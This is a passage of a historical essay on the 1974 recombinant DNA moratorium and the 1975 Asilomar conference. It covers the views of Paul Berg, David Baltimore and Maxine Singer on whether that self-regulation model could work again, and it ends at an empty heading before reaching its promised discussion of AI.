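# Paul Berg, David Baltimore and Maxine Singer on whether the Asilomar model of 1975 could work again, and what their views imply for AI

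## The 1974 moratorium, the 1975 meeting and the model drawn from them

The Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules took place in Pacific Grove, California, in February 1975. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met to decide whether to resume gene-splicing experiments that researchers had voluntarily stopped the year before. They agreed to resume under safety rules, which the US government soon applied to the laboratories it funded. "Asilomar" has since become shorthand for this way of handling a risky new technology, and people have invoked it in debates over gene editing and artificial intelligence.

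Three of the organisers later explained why they thought Asilomar had worked, and two of them doubted that the method suited later disputes. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who died in 2023, shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on recombinant DNA. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later at Caltech who died in 2025, shared a 1975 Nobel Prize for discoveries about tumour viruses. Maxine Singer, who died in 2024, was a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and co-wrote the first public warning about recombinant DNA.

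### The experiment that Berg put off

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, so that a cell can copy the combination. They use enzymes that cut DNA at particular sequences. Some of these enzymes leave short "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut by the same enzyme fit together, and a second enzyme seals the join. If one piece is a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy alongside their own), a bacterium that takes up the ring will pass the foreign gene to its descendants.

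Scientists worried about recombinant DNA before the technique worked. Berg's laboratory studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to splice SV40 genes into a plasmid and grow them in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan in June 1971 at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and Pollack feared that gut bacteria carrying its genes might escape and spread them through the population. Berg canvassed other scientists and postponed the bacterial step that autumn, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), the fullest chronology of the affair.

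The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives a different account, in which Berg had never planned to put the hybrids into bacteria. That is hard to reconcile with *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), which shows that copying SV40 genes in *E. coli* was the whole purpose of Mertz's project. Berg's group went on to join SV40 and bacterial DNA in the test tube. When Mertz was asked in 1972 whether she had put her own hybrids into *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed them in a steam steriliser.

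### Two letters

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) went further than Mertz had, using less alarming material. They joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the combined plasmid. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a specialist meeting that Singer chaired with Dieter Söll of Yale. Two younger researchers asked the chairs for a discussion of the hazards. With half a day left, the participants who were still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter.

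Singer and Söll drafted the letter. They wrote that nobody had yet established a hazard, but that "prudence suggests that the potential hazard be seriously considered", and they asked for a study committee. *Science* published the letter in September 1973.

The Academy turned to Berg. By then he was fielding calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), and who had given no thought to the danger. He gathered a small group at MIT for one day in April 1974, Baltimore among them. Their letter appeared in July with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen and Boyer, and asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

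- Type 1: building new plasmids that could carry antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacteria that lacked them, or that combined resistances in ways not found in nature.
- Type 2: linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signatories asked colleagues only to weigh carefully a third kind of work, joining animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria. They urged care because many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their requests would set back some worthwhile experiments.

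The National Library of Medicine calls compliance universal, as does Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI. Baltimore, in *Asilomar* (2017), a set of lecture slides, wrote that he knew of no violation "except in the USSR". He may have had in mind FERMENT, a programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, the Soviet Union had launched it before the Asilomar meeting.

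The letter did not provide for inspections, so "universal" can only mean that nobody learned of a breach. The halt also lasted only about seven months and covered a narrow range of experiments.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

Berg settled the invitation list himself. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, counted 82 American and 52 foreign scientists, as well as the organisers, staff and four lawyers, including himself. Sixteen reporters attended the meeting on condition that they file no stories until it ended. Baltimore opened the meeting by warning participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

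Agreement looked unlikely for most of the week. Three working groups had prepared proposals, on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, and specialists in each field suspected the others of wanting to restrict them. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and a signatory of the 1974 letter, now called for an end to the moratorium without the plasmid group's detailed restrictions. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, helped more by pressing for biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This gave the participants something to design, and one group stayed up that night sketching a safer virus for carrying genes.

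The lawyers spoke on the last evening. Alexander Capron told the scientists that the public, acting through government and law, would insist on a say. Dworkin explained negligence, workers' compensation and workplace safety law, and told them that they might be liable if their work injured anyone. He wrote that the scientists found these points, which were elementary to lawyers, "novel, shocking, and frightening". He advised them to err on the side of regulating themselves too strictly if they wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them. Berg later recalled that the lawyers had "put the fear of God into the audience".

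The organisers then worked through most of the night on a statement, and several told Dworkin the next day that the legal session had strongly affected the statement. The prospect of lawsuits and outside control therefore contributed to the self-restraint for which people remember Asilomar.

Participants received the text at 8:30 the next morning and had to finish by noon. Brenner forced an early vote on the main point: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." A show of hands was overwhelmingly in favour. The details caused more difficulty, and when Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who complained that the organisers were railroading the meeting. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. The organisers redrafted the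 statement afterwards, so the vote is good evidence that participants agreed on the principle but weaker evidence that they agreed on each rule.

### Matching containment to risk

The final text, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), by Berg, Baltimore, Brenner, Richard Roblin and Singer, is based on two principles. Researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment, and the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment means keeping an organism from escaping, either physically with laboratory barriers or biologically with weakened strains. The organisers set out four levels of containment.

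| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that should be no more harmful, or harder to treat, than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, hosts and plasmids that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
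| High | Organisms whose effects could be severe | Air locks, showers on exit, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened strains |

For example, a researcher who wanted to copy a frog gene in *E. coli* needed only a low-risk laboratory and the safest available strain, unless the gene made a known toxin or virus. Because frogs are cold-blooded, the organisers thought their DNA was less likely than a mammal's to contain hidden viruses dangerous to people. The same experiment with monkey DNA required a moderate-risk laboratory and a demonstrably weakened strain. Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic would require the high-risk laboratory.

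Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture able to make harmful products. The organisers described all their assignments as provisional, to move up or down with experience, and expected that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they feared.

### What the organisers left off the agenda

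In his opening remarks Baltimore ruled out two subjects, the genetic alteration of human beings and biological warfare. Cobb quotes him calling recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" while explaining that the meeting was not designed to deal with that use. The plasmid working group had wanted the conference to call for a treaty against the military use of altered microbes, but the organisers left that out of their draft. Berg's compromise, which passed, was that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available.

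Commercial use was not explicitly excluded, but it hardly came up. Stanford had applied for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Berg knew about the application, but most participants did not. According to Yi, he worried that publicity about the patent might derail the discussion of safety. Critics have long faulted the meeting for this narrow agenda, though the narrow focus also made agreement in three and a half days conceivable.

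### The NIH guidelines and what became of the hazards

The day after the meeting, the NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They graded physical containment from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, the kind of laboratory used for the deadliest known germs. Biological containment ranged from EK1 to EK3. An EK2 strain of *E. coli* had to be so weak that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

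The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, because the agency could withhold its grants. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and Congress debated stricter bills without passing any.

Researchers followed the NIH rules less consistently than they had followed the moratorium. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF, on a team racing to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi recounts that the team kept working with the resulting bacteria for some weeks after discovering the breach before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at about that time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

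The rules loosened, but not substantially until the end of 1978. By then, scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. Biologists had also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a bacterium was unlikely to produce proteins from natural animal genes by accident. Baltimore thought the rules could be loosened gradually because the guidelines "were not law and were judged by scientists". Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

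None of the accidents that the participants feared has happened. Baltimore wrote that "no danger has ever materialized" and that, looking back, the guidelines were too strict. The lack of accidents could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger never existed, but the findings of the late 1970s point mostly to the second. Fredrickson, who had directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, argued that nobody should judge the meeting by this record, since the participants could not have known it in 1975. Deliberate misuse, which the organisers had set aside, did occur. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union succeeded in applying recombinant DNA to its weapons work.

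### The parts of the Asilomar model

Baltimore described the "Asilomar Process" as experts deciding how to move forward with a new capability. In the Asilomar model, researchers halt risky work themselves, meet to judge the hazard, and resume under graded safety rules that they revise as evidence comes in. The events of 1973 to 1978 break it down further:

1. The people doing the research spot a possible hazard and publicise it before it has harmed anyone.
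2. They voluntarily stop a narrow class of experiments for a limited time and carry on with the rest.
3. Experts from many countries meet to judge the hazard, with reporters in the room.
4. They keep the agenda to safety.
5. They let work resume under containment that rises with the estimated risk, and keep the most dangerous experiments on hold.
6. A public funder makes the agreed rules a condition of its grants.
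7. Scientists tighten or loosen the rules as they learn more.

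## Paul Berg: publicly funded scientists must act before companies dominate

Berg considered the Asilomar meeting a success in a 2008 essay for *Nature*. In the 33 years since the meeting, researchers had done countless experiments with recombinant DNA, and he knew of none that had endangered public health. But he doubted that the same kind of meeting would settle the disputes of 2008, and he warned that scientists could act too late to shape the rules for a new technology.

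### Two claims in the 2008 essay

Berg thought a conference like Asilomar could not help with newer controversies, such as those over fetal tissue, embryonic stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. *Asilomar '75* (2008), a biologist's blog post, reproduces these examples. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes his view that a conference seeking consensus among such contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

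Berg also wrote that scientists from publicly funded institutions should find common cause with the public, as early as possible, on how to regulate a new technology. In the passage Grace quotes, he warned that once corporate scientists "begin to dominate the research enterprise, it will simply be too late". According to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, he explained that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions and so could get together and voice their opinions. He thought economic self-interest now surrounded many issues in science and technology.

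Either claim could be true without the other. People would still disagree about embryos if every stem-cell researcher worked at a university, and a field run by companies might face a purely technical hazard. So Berg did not rule out another Asilomar. He advised publicly funded scientists who spotted a technical hazard early to do something like what he had done in 1974.

Neither claim depends on public distrust of scientists. Berg wrote that science fiction had fed public fears, and gave the example of Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a novel about a microbe that wipes out an Arizona town. He also recalled that many scientists had expected public debate to hold back their work, but he thought it had encouraged responsible discussion. In these passages, he describes a public that is frightened or divided over values, but that scientists can still win over if they start soon enough.

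### What Berg said between 2000 and 2015

A quarter of a century after Asilomar, Berg conceded that "we overestimated the risks" (quoted in Grace), but he defended the caution because nobody had any data to go on.

In a 2004 essay on Asilomar, Berg wrote, "First and foremost, we gained the public's trust". He thought the scientists had earned it because those who raised the alarm had the most to lose from a halt. He and Singer had made a similar point in a 1995 article, writing that scientists benefited in the long run from having been open.

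Berg had sounded very different in 1977, when he told a senator during the debate in Congress that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues, according to Distillations. Critics also dispute that Asilomar won much trust. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that opposes using Asilomar as a model for gene editing, quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." According to the essay, trust took years or even decades to build, and the scientists added a few public-interest members to the NIH's advisory committee only when threatened with legislation. The critics have the stronger case, since Congress would hardly have spent 1977 debating tighter controls if Asilomar had settled the matter. Asilomar therefore did not achieve what Berg advises, which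 is to find common cause with the public early.

By 2011 Berg was stressing that the meeting's agenda had been narrow. In an interview with the biologist Larry Goldstein for iBiology, a site that publishes talks by scientists, he said that leaving out ethics and genetic testing and talking about "real experiments" had been a smart decision in retrospect. He also thought that discussing new science along with the risks had kept participants engaged. He told Grace in 2015 that scientists would have found a meeting on risk alone boring and that many would not have come.

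In that 2015 conversation, Berg's clearest example of the method failing was embryonic stem-cell research. Scientists and others had held several conferences on it without reaching consensus on anything. Berg was sure the research was not dangerous, and the participants argued instead about when life begins, where "people spoke past each other". Baltimore took the same view of stem cells. Berg said attempts at agreement on genetically modified food had failed in a similar way, because ethical, religious and political questions took priority over scientific ones. He thought Asilomar had avoided this problem, and that its participants had also felt they had to reach an answer.

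Berg had taken a side in that dispute. After Californians voted to fund stem-cell research, he told Discover magazine that President Bush's restrictions were ill advised, and he objected to members of Congress denying the whole country a possible therapy because the technology offended them. Someone who thought embryo research was wrong might say that the meetings failed because scientists like Berg treated the moral question as an obstacle. That explanation would still support his prediction, because the two sides would have no shared question to settle.

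Berg's 2008 list of hopeless subjects included germ-line gene therapy, which makes changes that a patient's children would inherit. Yet in March 2015 he and Baltimore belonged to a group that, according to Issues in Science and Technology, proposed a worldwide moratorium on such changes. This does not contradict his 2008 essay, which was about consensus conferences. But Berg evidently still thought that scientists could usefully call for a halt on a morally disputed subject, even if they could not settle the dispute.

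### Industry obeyed the rules

Berg's other claim, about companies, seems surprising given something else he told Grace. Many people expected industry to ignore the NIH guidelines because they were voluntary for companies. Berg said he had never worried about this, and that industry had followed them more closely than almost any academic centre.

One of his reasons was that companies had laboratories and plants in the middle of communities, and he guessed that neighbours would have picketed them and shut them down if they had flouted the rules. Companies also had the money to build very secure facilities, whereas universities could afford only simple changes to their existing laboratories. Baltimore similarly told Grace that companies feared bad publicity and respected the expertise of the people giving the advice.

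If companies obeyed so well, it is not obvious why their dominance should make it "too late". Berg was probably thinking about who writes the rules. His sentence is about finding "the best way to regulate", and the reason he gave was that scientists in public institutions were free to speak up. Companies in the 1970s followed rules that other people had written. They could hardly have written them themselves, because by Berg's account most corporate laboratories employed nobody who understood the technique for the first five or ten years. His own department ran a programme to teach it to them.

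The NIH also had financial power over researchers that it would lack in a field run by companies. Baltimore estimated that the agency then supplied more than 90 per cent of research money, and private funders such as the American Cancer Society agreed to apply its rules too. Berg did not make this argument in the passages on companies, but it strengthens his case.

His claim about compliance is weaker than it sounds, though, because it rests on the memories of two organisers some forty years later. Stanford said it would use its patent on the Cohen-Boyer method to make companies follow the guidelines as a condition of any licence, but Yi finds little evidence that this kept the technology under effective control.

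The best-documented company is Genentech, which Boyer founded with Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, to make medicines with recombinant DNA. Yi shows that it avoided the guidelines' restrictions without breaking them. Copying the human insulin gene from human DNA required a P4 laboratory, the strictest kind, in case unknown fragments of the DNA carried a hidden virus. Boyer therefore arranged for two chemists at the City of Hope hospital in southern California, Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, to build an insulin gene from scratch. The restrictions did not apply to an artificial gene because it contained no unknown fragments. Riggs later said that the controversy had "influenced a change in the plan".

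This was arguably good for safety, since Genentech avoided the material that worried people. But Genentech also won the race for human insulin partly because of what the guidelines left out. A company that can gain so much from the exact wording of a rule has a strong reason to want a say in the next version.

The distinction between industry and universities is also less clear than Berg made it. Genentech's early insulin work took place in Boyer's university laboratory, with $100,000 from the investment firm Kleiner Perkins. The UCSF researchers who used an uncertified plasmid in 1977 were academics, but they too were in the race for insulin.

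### Genentech and the threat of a ban

In the 2011 interview, which Grace quotes at length, Berg described a different role for money. He recalled that after the guidelines appeared in 1976, critics complained that they were too lax or that scientists could not be trusted to follow them. Congress, he said, then "set on a course" to prohibit recombinant DNA research. Berg spent a lot of time in Congress and remembered a senator from Arkansas who admitted that he had never got through high school chemistry, called the research the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country, and recommended a ban.

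Berg said he was cynical enough to believe that the founding of Genentech and its first sale of shares ended all this. Once people saw a commercial future in the technology, he said, prohibiting it was "like shooting yourself in the foot". Goldstein asked whether the promise of insulin for children had been the winning message. Berg agreed that it was a message, but he thought the atmosphere changed because people saw companies starting up.

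The dates fit this only in part.

| Date | Genentech | Rules and politics |
|---|---|---|
| April 1976 | Boyer and Swanson found the company | |
| June 1976 | | The NIH publishes its guidelines |
| 1977 | In December it announces a human hormone, somatostatin, made in bacteria | Congress debates stricter controls |
| September 1978 | It produces human insulin in bacteria, and Eli Lilly signs a contract | |
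| End of 1978 | | The NIH loosens the guidelines; Congress has passed no bill |
| October 1980 | It sells shares to the public for the first time | |

Genentech's share sale came about two years too late to have saved the research from Congress. The company was founded before the main debate, too early to explain a sudden change. The only commercial events at the right time were the two products and the Lilly contract. They may well have impressed politicians, and Berg said that what mattered was when "you actually saw something happen". He was speaking more than thirty years later and may have merged several years of news about Genentech into one event.

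In the same two years, biologists produced evidence that the hazards were smaller than they had feared. Scientists also lobbied hard. Singer testified against the bills, and Yi describes Cohen as heavily involved in opposing them. Yi partly agrees with Berg, since he thinks the movement for private ownership of genetic engineering contributed to the relaxation of the NIH rules. But commercial promise was probably one cause among several, and the chronology doesn't show that it was the decisive one.

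The threat was real in at least one place, Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976 the city council halted this kind of research at Harvard and MIT for three months, and later extended the halt to six. It also set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

Berg told the Genentech story with some relief, because he thought a ban would have been a mistake. Yet the story is also the best support for his 2008 warning. If the prospect of profit can make politicians drop a bad restriction, it can presumably make them drop a good one. "Too late" would then apply to the public as much as to companies, since people who expect jobs and medicines from a technology are less willing to limit it.

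### Commercial hopes before the meeting

Berg's contrast also assumes that the scientists of 1975 were fairly free of commercial interests. Yi shows that these interests predated the moratorium. In 1969 a Stanford graduate student, Peter Lobban, proposed using bacteria to make human hormones. In 1973 John Morrow, a student in Berg's laboratory, worked with Cohen and Boyer to copy a frog gene in *E. coli*, the first animal gene to be copied in bacteria. The *New York Times* reported the result in May 1974 and predicted that bacteria would produce insulin for diabetics.

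Niels Reimers, who managed patents at Stanford, read the article and approached the scientists. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen was hesitant too, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave the profits to private industry. Cohen submitted his formal description of the invention on 24 June 1974. A month later *Science* published the moratorium letter, which he and Boyer had signed.

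In January 1975, the month before Asilomar, Morrow wrote to Berg about the patent. He also told Cohen and Boyer that he would not sign away his claim as a co-inventor, and asked how they could patent work that the NIH had mainly paid for. On 10 February, two weeks before the meeting, Reimers reported on discussions with Stanford's biochemists about how the university would look if it sought a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". They considered dropping the application or giving the invention to an outside body, but Stanford went ahead with the application.

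Berg did not tell the participants. If he had, people might have thought the scientists wanted rules of any kind so that they could end the moratorium and collect the royalties, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), a summary of a *Nature* article. The patent eventually earned about $255 million for the two universities and the inventors.

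So the scientists who could supposedly speak freely in 1975, including the chief organiser, were already keeping a commercial secret. Robert Helling, another co-author of the early experiments, asked Cohen about the patent during the meeting, and Cohen refused to discuss it.

The difference Berg describes is therefore one of degree, though still a large one. No company had a product made with recombinant DNA in 1975, and most participants had no share in the patent. A few people from industry attended, including some from Eli Lilly, the main producer of insulin, but they did not run the research. Yi's evidence weakens the claim that the profession was disinterested more than it weakens Berg's advice to act early. Stanford applied for its patent about four months after the moratorium letter, and Genentech was founded 14 months after Asilomar, before the NIH had finished its guidelines.

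Scientists could also lose a great deal by holding back, even in a publicly funded field. Janet Mertz, whose plan to copy tumour-virus genes had started the controversy, worked out a much easier way of joining DNA in 1972. She might have been the first to copy a foreign gene in bacteria, but she gave up the experiment because of the possible danger. Cohen and Boyer used her method with safer material, and the patent named them but not her. Fewer people might make Mertz's choice in a field with more money at stake.

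By the end of 1980, Berg and two Stanford colleagues had helped to found DNAX, a biotechnology institute that the drug company Schering-Plough bought in 1982, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Molecular Biology and a Changing Academic Landscape, 1980-present*. The founders let their staff publish freely. Berg evidently did not think scientists had to stay out of companies. His warning in 2008 was about companies leading a field before anyone has agreed on the rules.

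## Baltimore, Singer and other participants: a method for safety questions, not for moral ones

David Baltimore agreed with Berg that Asilomar worked because the organisers limited it to science. He said less than Berg about companies and more about who is entitled to answer a given question. In 2015 he told Grace that the people at Asilomar knew about the moral issues but, as scientists, felt unqualified to settle them for the rest of civilisation.

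### Why Baltimore preferred guidelines to laws

Caltech interviewed Baltimore in 2015 and asked whether the organisers had regulated themselves to keep the government out. He said no. They had thought scientists were "uniquely capable" of putting the new technique in perspective, and he said they might even have concluded that a law was needed. They later decided to avoid legislation because it is "very hard to undo" and they expected the science to change. He believed events had gone very much as they had hoped. Researchers studied the hazards and found less and less to worry about, and the rules could change accordingly.

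This explains why Baltimore could call the guidelines too strict in hindsight and still defend them. An over-strict guideline slows research for a few years if the people in charge can relax it, whereas an over-strict law might last for decades. In his 2017 slides, Baltimore treated the guidelines' gradual relaxation as the key to what followed, above all the discovery of how damaged genes cause cancer.

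His denial about keeping the government out is harder to accept. Grace quotes Singer writing in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", and cites Herbert Boyer's opinion that the attempt to forestall government regulation looked self-serving. Scientists can want flexible rules and also want to write those rules themselves. The combination worked in the 1970s partly because the evidence turned out to be reassuring. Nobody knows whether the same people would have tightened the rules as readily as they relaxed them if the evidence had pointed to danger, and Grace could not tell whether they would have shut down a large part of their own field.

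Baltimore also told Caltech that, to his knowledge, scientists had never broken the rules. The insulin team at UCSF had broken them in 1977.

### Gene editing and the December 2015 summit

The Caltech interview was mainly about CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that lets researchers make precise changes to DNA. Earlier that year Baltimore had joined a group of scientists and ethicists in Napa, California, to discuss its use. His greatest worry was that it could be used to make heritable changes in people.

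He saw a safety problem and a moral problem in it. The safety problem was that the tool might alter DNA the researcher had not meant to change. Most DNA does not code for proteins, so a mistake could go unnoticed and still pass to descendants. Scientists can measure how often such mistakes happen and try to reduce them, much as they tested weakened bacteria in the 1970s.

Baltimore gave two extreme cases to illustrate the moral problem. Removing the gene for Huntington's disease, which does severe damage in later life, seemed to him "an unalloyed good", although he left open whether editing was the best way to do it. He saw making a child more intelligent as a cultural question, and also as a much harder technical one because many genes affect intelligence. He said the cases in between were judgement calls that society would make in the end.

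He didn't explain how society would do this. He recognised that someone could go ahead in a country where the others had no control, and thought the best defence was to make society's consensus unmistakable. He thought scientists could at least offer moral guidelines, because they belong to an international community. That is a larger moral role than one would expect from someone who thought scientists unqualified to answer such questions in 1975.

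By 2017 Baltimore was giving more weight to the views of people outside science. He told the NIH that the questions about embryos and gene alteration were "religious, ethical and moral" and did not belong to scientists alone. He said the public needed to be more involved in deciding them, "even though that is hard to arrange".

Baltimore's example of a first attempt was the international summit on gene editing in December 2015. According to Caltech Magazine's *Threading the Needle*, he led its organising committee, and scientific societies from the United States, Britain and China sponsored it. He said it had relatively fewer scientists than Asilomar and more representatives of the public, and called it "a start toward a post-Asilomar Process".

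"A start" seems about right. The summit had a different mix of participants, but scientific societies still convened it and a scientist still ran the committee. Baltimore also described public involvement largely as education, which doesn't by itself give people a part in decisions. He counted press coverage among Asilomar's great benefits because it began to teach people about the new biology, and said that scientists now spent long hours informing the public.

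### Where Baltimore thought the old method might still work

Baltimore suggested to Grace that something like Asilomar might help with one later question, which was what research on viruses, particularly influenza, scientists should publish. He thought some results might be too dangerous to publish because they would help someone make a biological weapon. He admitted that the question was not purely scientific, but thought it was close enough for scientists to discuss usefully. In 2015 journal editors made the decision.

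The suggestion fits his reasoning. Virologists can estimate how much a paper would help someone make a weapon, and hardly any of them want to do that, so they mostly disagree about facts. In debates about embryos, people agree on most of the facts but disagree about what moral obligations we have to an embryo.

It also brings scientists back to biological warfare, which Baltimore had kept off the agenda in 1975. Soon after the meeting, though, he wrote to Fred Iklé at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warning that recombinant DNA might make biological warfare more dangerous and asking whether the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, would cover this work. He apparently considered weapons a matter for governments but thought scientists could handle publication themselves.

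### What Singer said herself

Singer also wanted to avoid a law. In an undated remark quoted in Valentino's *Maxine F. Singer*, a profile for her National Medal of Science, she said the organisers had succeeded in getting "reasonable regulations but not legislation". Grace quotes her explaining in 1977 that, because the hazards were guesswork, containment under such rules should start high and change only on substantial evidence, with a review at least once a year. She said this before the rules had loosened, so it is better evidence of the original intention than anything the organisers recalled decades later.

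Singer was more optimistic than Berg about using the approach elsewhere. According to a National Library of Medicine account that Grace quotes, she suggested applying it to the approval of all new biological technologies, including genetically modified crops. Berg listed those crops among the subjects that an Asilomar conference could not help with. The two views are compatible, since Berg was talking about a meeting that tries to reach consensus and Singer about how officials approve products.

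She thought people should discuss future applications, but that it was too soon to make policy for them. In 1978 she called predicting the dates of discoveries "a foolish exercise doomed to failure".

Singer talked about morality at greater length in the late 1980s, in a television interview with Bill Moyers, *Maxine Singer*. She blamed the misuse of knowledge on the same human failings that had always led people to do evil, not on science. She also said that the strongest resistance to genetic engineering of human beings had come from scientists. When Moyers cited a poll in which 40 per cent of Americans thought it morally wrong to alter genes, she attributed this view to a lack of understanding.

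Baltimore thought more people should help decide moral questions, while Singer seems to have thought these questions mostly needed people who knew more biology. Yet one of her examples shows how little a safety review can do. Genetic engineering had made human growth hormone cheap, and some parents were buying it to turn healthy children into athletes. She blamed "greedy, thoughtless parents" and not the scientist who had copied the gene. That may be fair, but following the 1976 guidelines could not have prevented this use of the hormone, because nothing had escaped from a laboratory.

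Singer may also have become satisfied with Asilomar only later. William Blanpied, an official at the National Science Foundation, said in the 1980s that she had sworn not to touch another public policy issue for 100 years, and that Baltimore had also been very negative about the aftermath. Blanpied's account is second-hand, but it resembles Berg's complaint in 1977 that the affair had become a nightmare.

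### What Singer signed with Berg

In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, written for the twentieth anniversary of Asilomar, Berg and Singer (1995) recommended that other regulators copy the way the NIH had revised its rules. They thought governments often made the mistake of either restricting a substance only after it had done dramatic harm or keeping strict rules long after they knew the risk was minimal. As an example of the second mistake, they cited crop rules, which were stricter for a plant with one precisely known genetic change than for a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones.

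They were ambivalent about commerce. They wrote that patients and farmers would not benefit without private investment, and that investors might stay away without patents. But the new ties between universities and companies "challenge our ability to maintain the openness and trust" on which basic research depends. This is much milder than Berg's 2008 warning about companies dominating research, and it's impossible to tell how much of it came from Singer. She showed no such worry in the Moyers interview. When he asked whether manipulating genes for profit would encourage a materialistic view of human nature, she called the idea "bunk".

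Berg and Singer expected the next disputes to be harder. Religious leaders were campaigning against patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals, arguing that these were creations of God. Berg and Singer wrote that scientists who made genes from chemicals did not think of human DNA as holy. They called for vigorous public debate and better science education, but did not propose another conference.

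### The reunion of 2000

Many of the original leaders returned to Asilomar in 2000, joined by social scientists, historians, government officials and ethicists, to discuss whether the outcome of 1975 would still be possible, or desirable. The organizer, probably the lawyer Alexander Capron, described the event in a 2015 article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*. He had been one of four non-scientists assigned to warn the 1975 participants about legal and social penalties.

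He reported a consensus among the group, which included outside scholars as well as the organisers, that the 1975 conference had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions to safety. His own conclusion went further. He wrote that gene editing had almost erased the line between basic research and medical use, and that a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested and unrepresentative to deal with it. He thought experts should clarify the issues and leave policy to a more democratic process.

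### Watson and Cohen: too much caution even about safety

James Watson and Stanley Cohen doubted that the method had worked well for safety. Cobb describes Watson and Joshua Lederberg as opposing both the pause and any declaration by the meeting, although Watson had signed the 1974 letter. In 1979 Watson wrote of the diseases that recombinant DNA might cause, "I would not spend a penny trying to see if they exist". A summary of his position in Grace compares the research to walking through a jungle, where you don't know that it is dangerous until a tiger eats you.

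Learning from mistakes is sensible only if most people survive them. Berg told Grace that an altered microbe could multiply indefinitely once it escaped, so nobody could keep a mistake local.

Cohen objected more to how the organisers ran the meeting. He remembered an "almost religious fervor" and said he had never before seen scientists afraid to speak their minds about a scientific issue. Boyer called the week a nightmare. Both men had their own experiments and patent at stake. But if Cohen was right about the fear, the lopsided votes are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

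Other scientists thought the rules were too weak. In 1975 Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School led 48 biologists in a petition to the NIH, complaining that its committee's draft guidelines substantially lowered the standard of safety. The committee then reworked the draft. Even with ethics left out, experts argued about the hazards for several years, and most came to agree as evidence accumulated. Experiments could not have produced similar agreement about when life begins.

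### Critics of the narrow agenda

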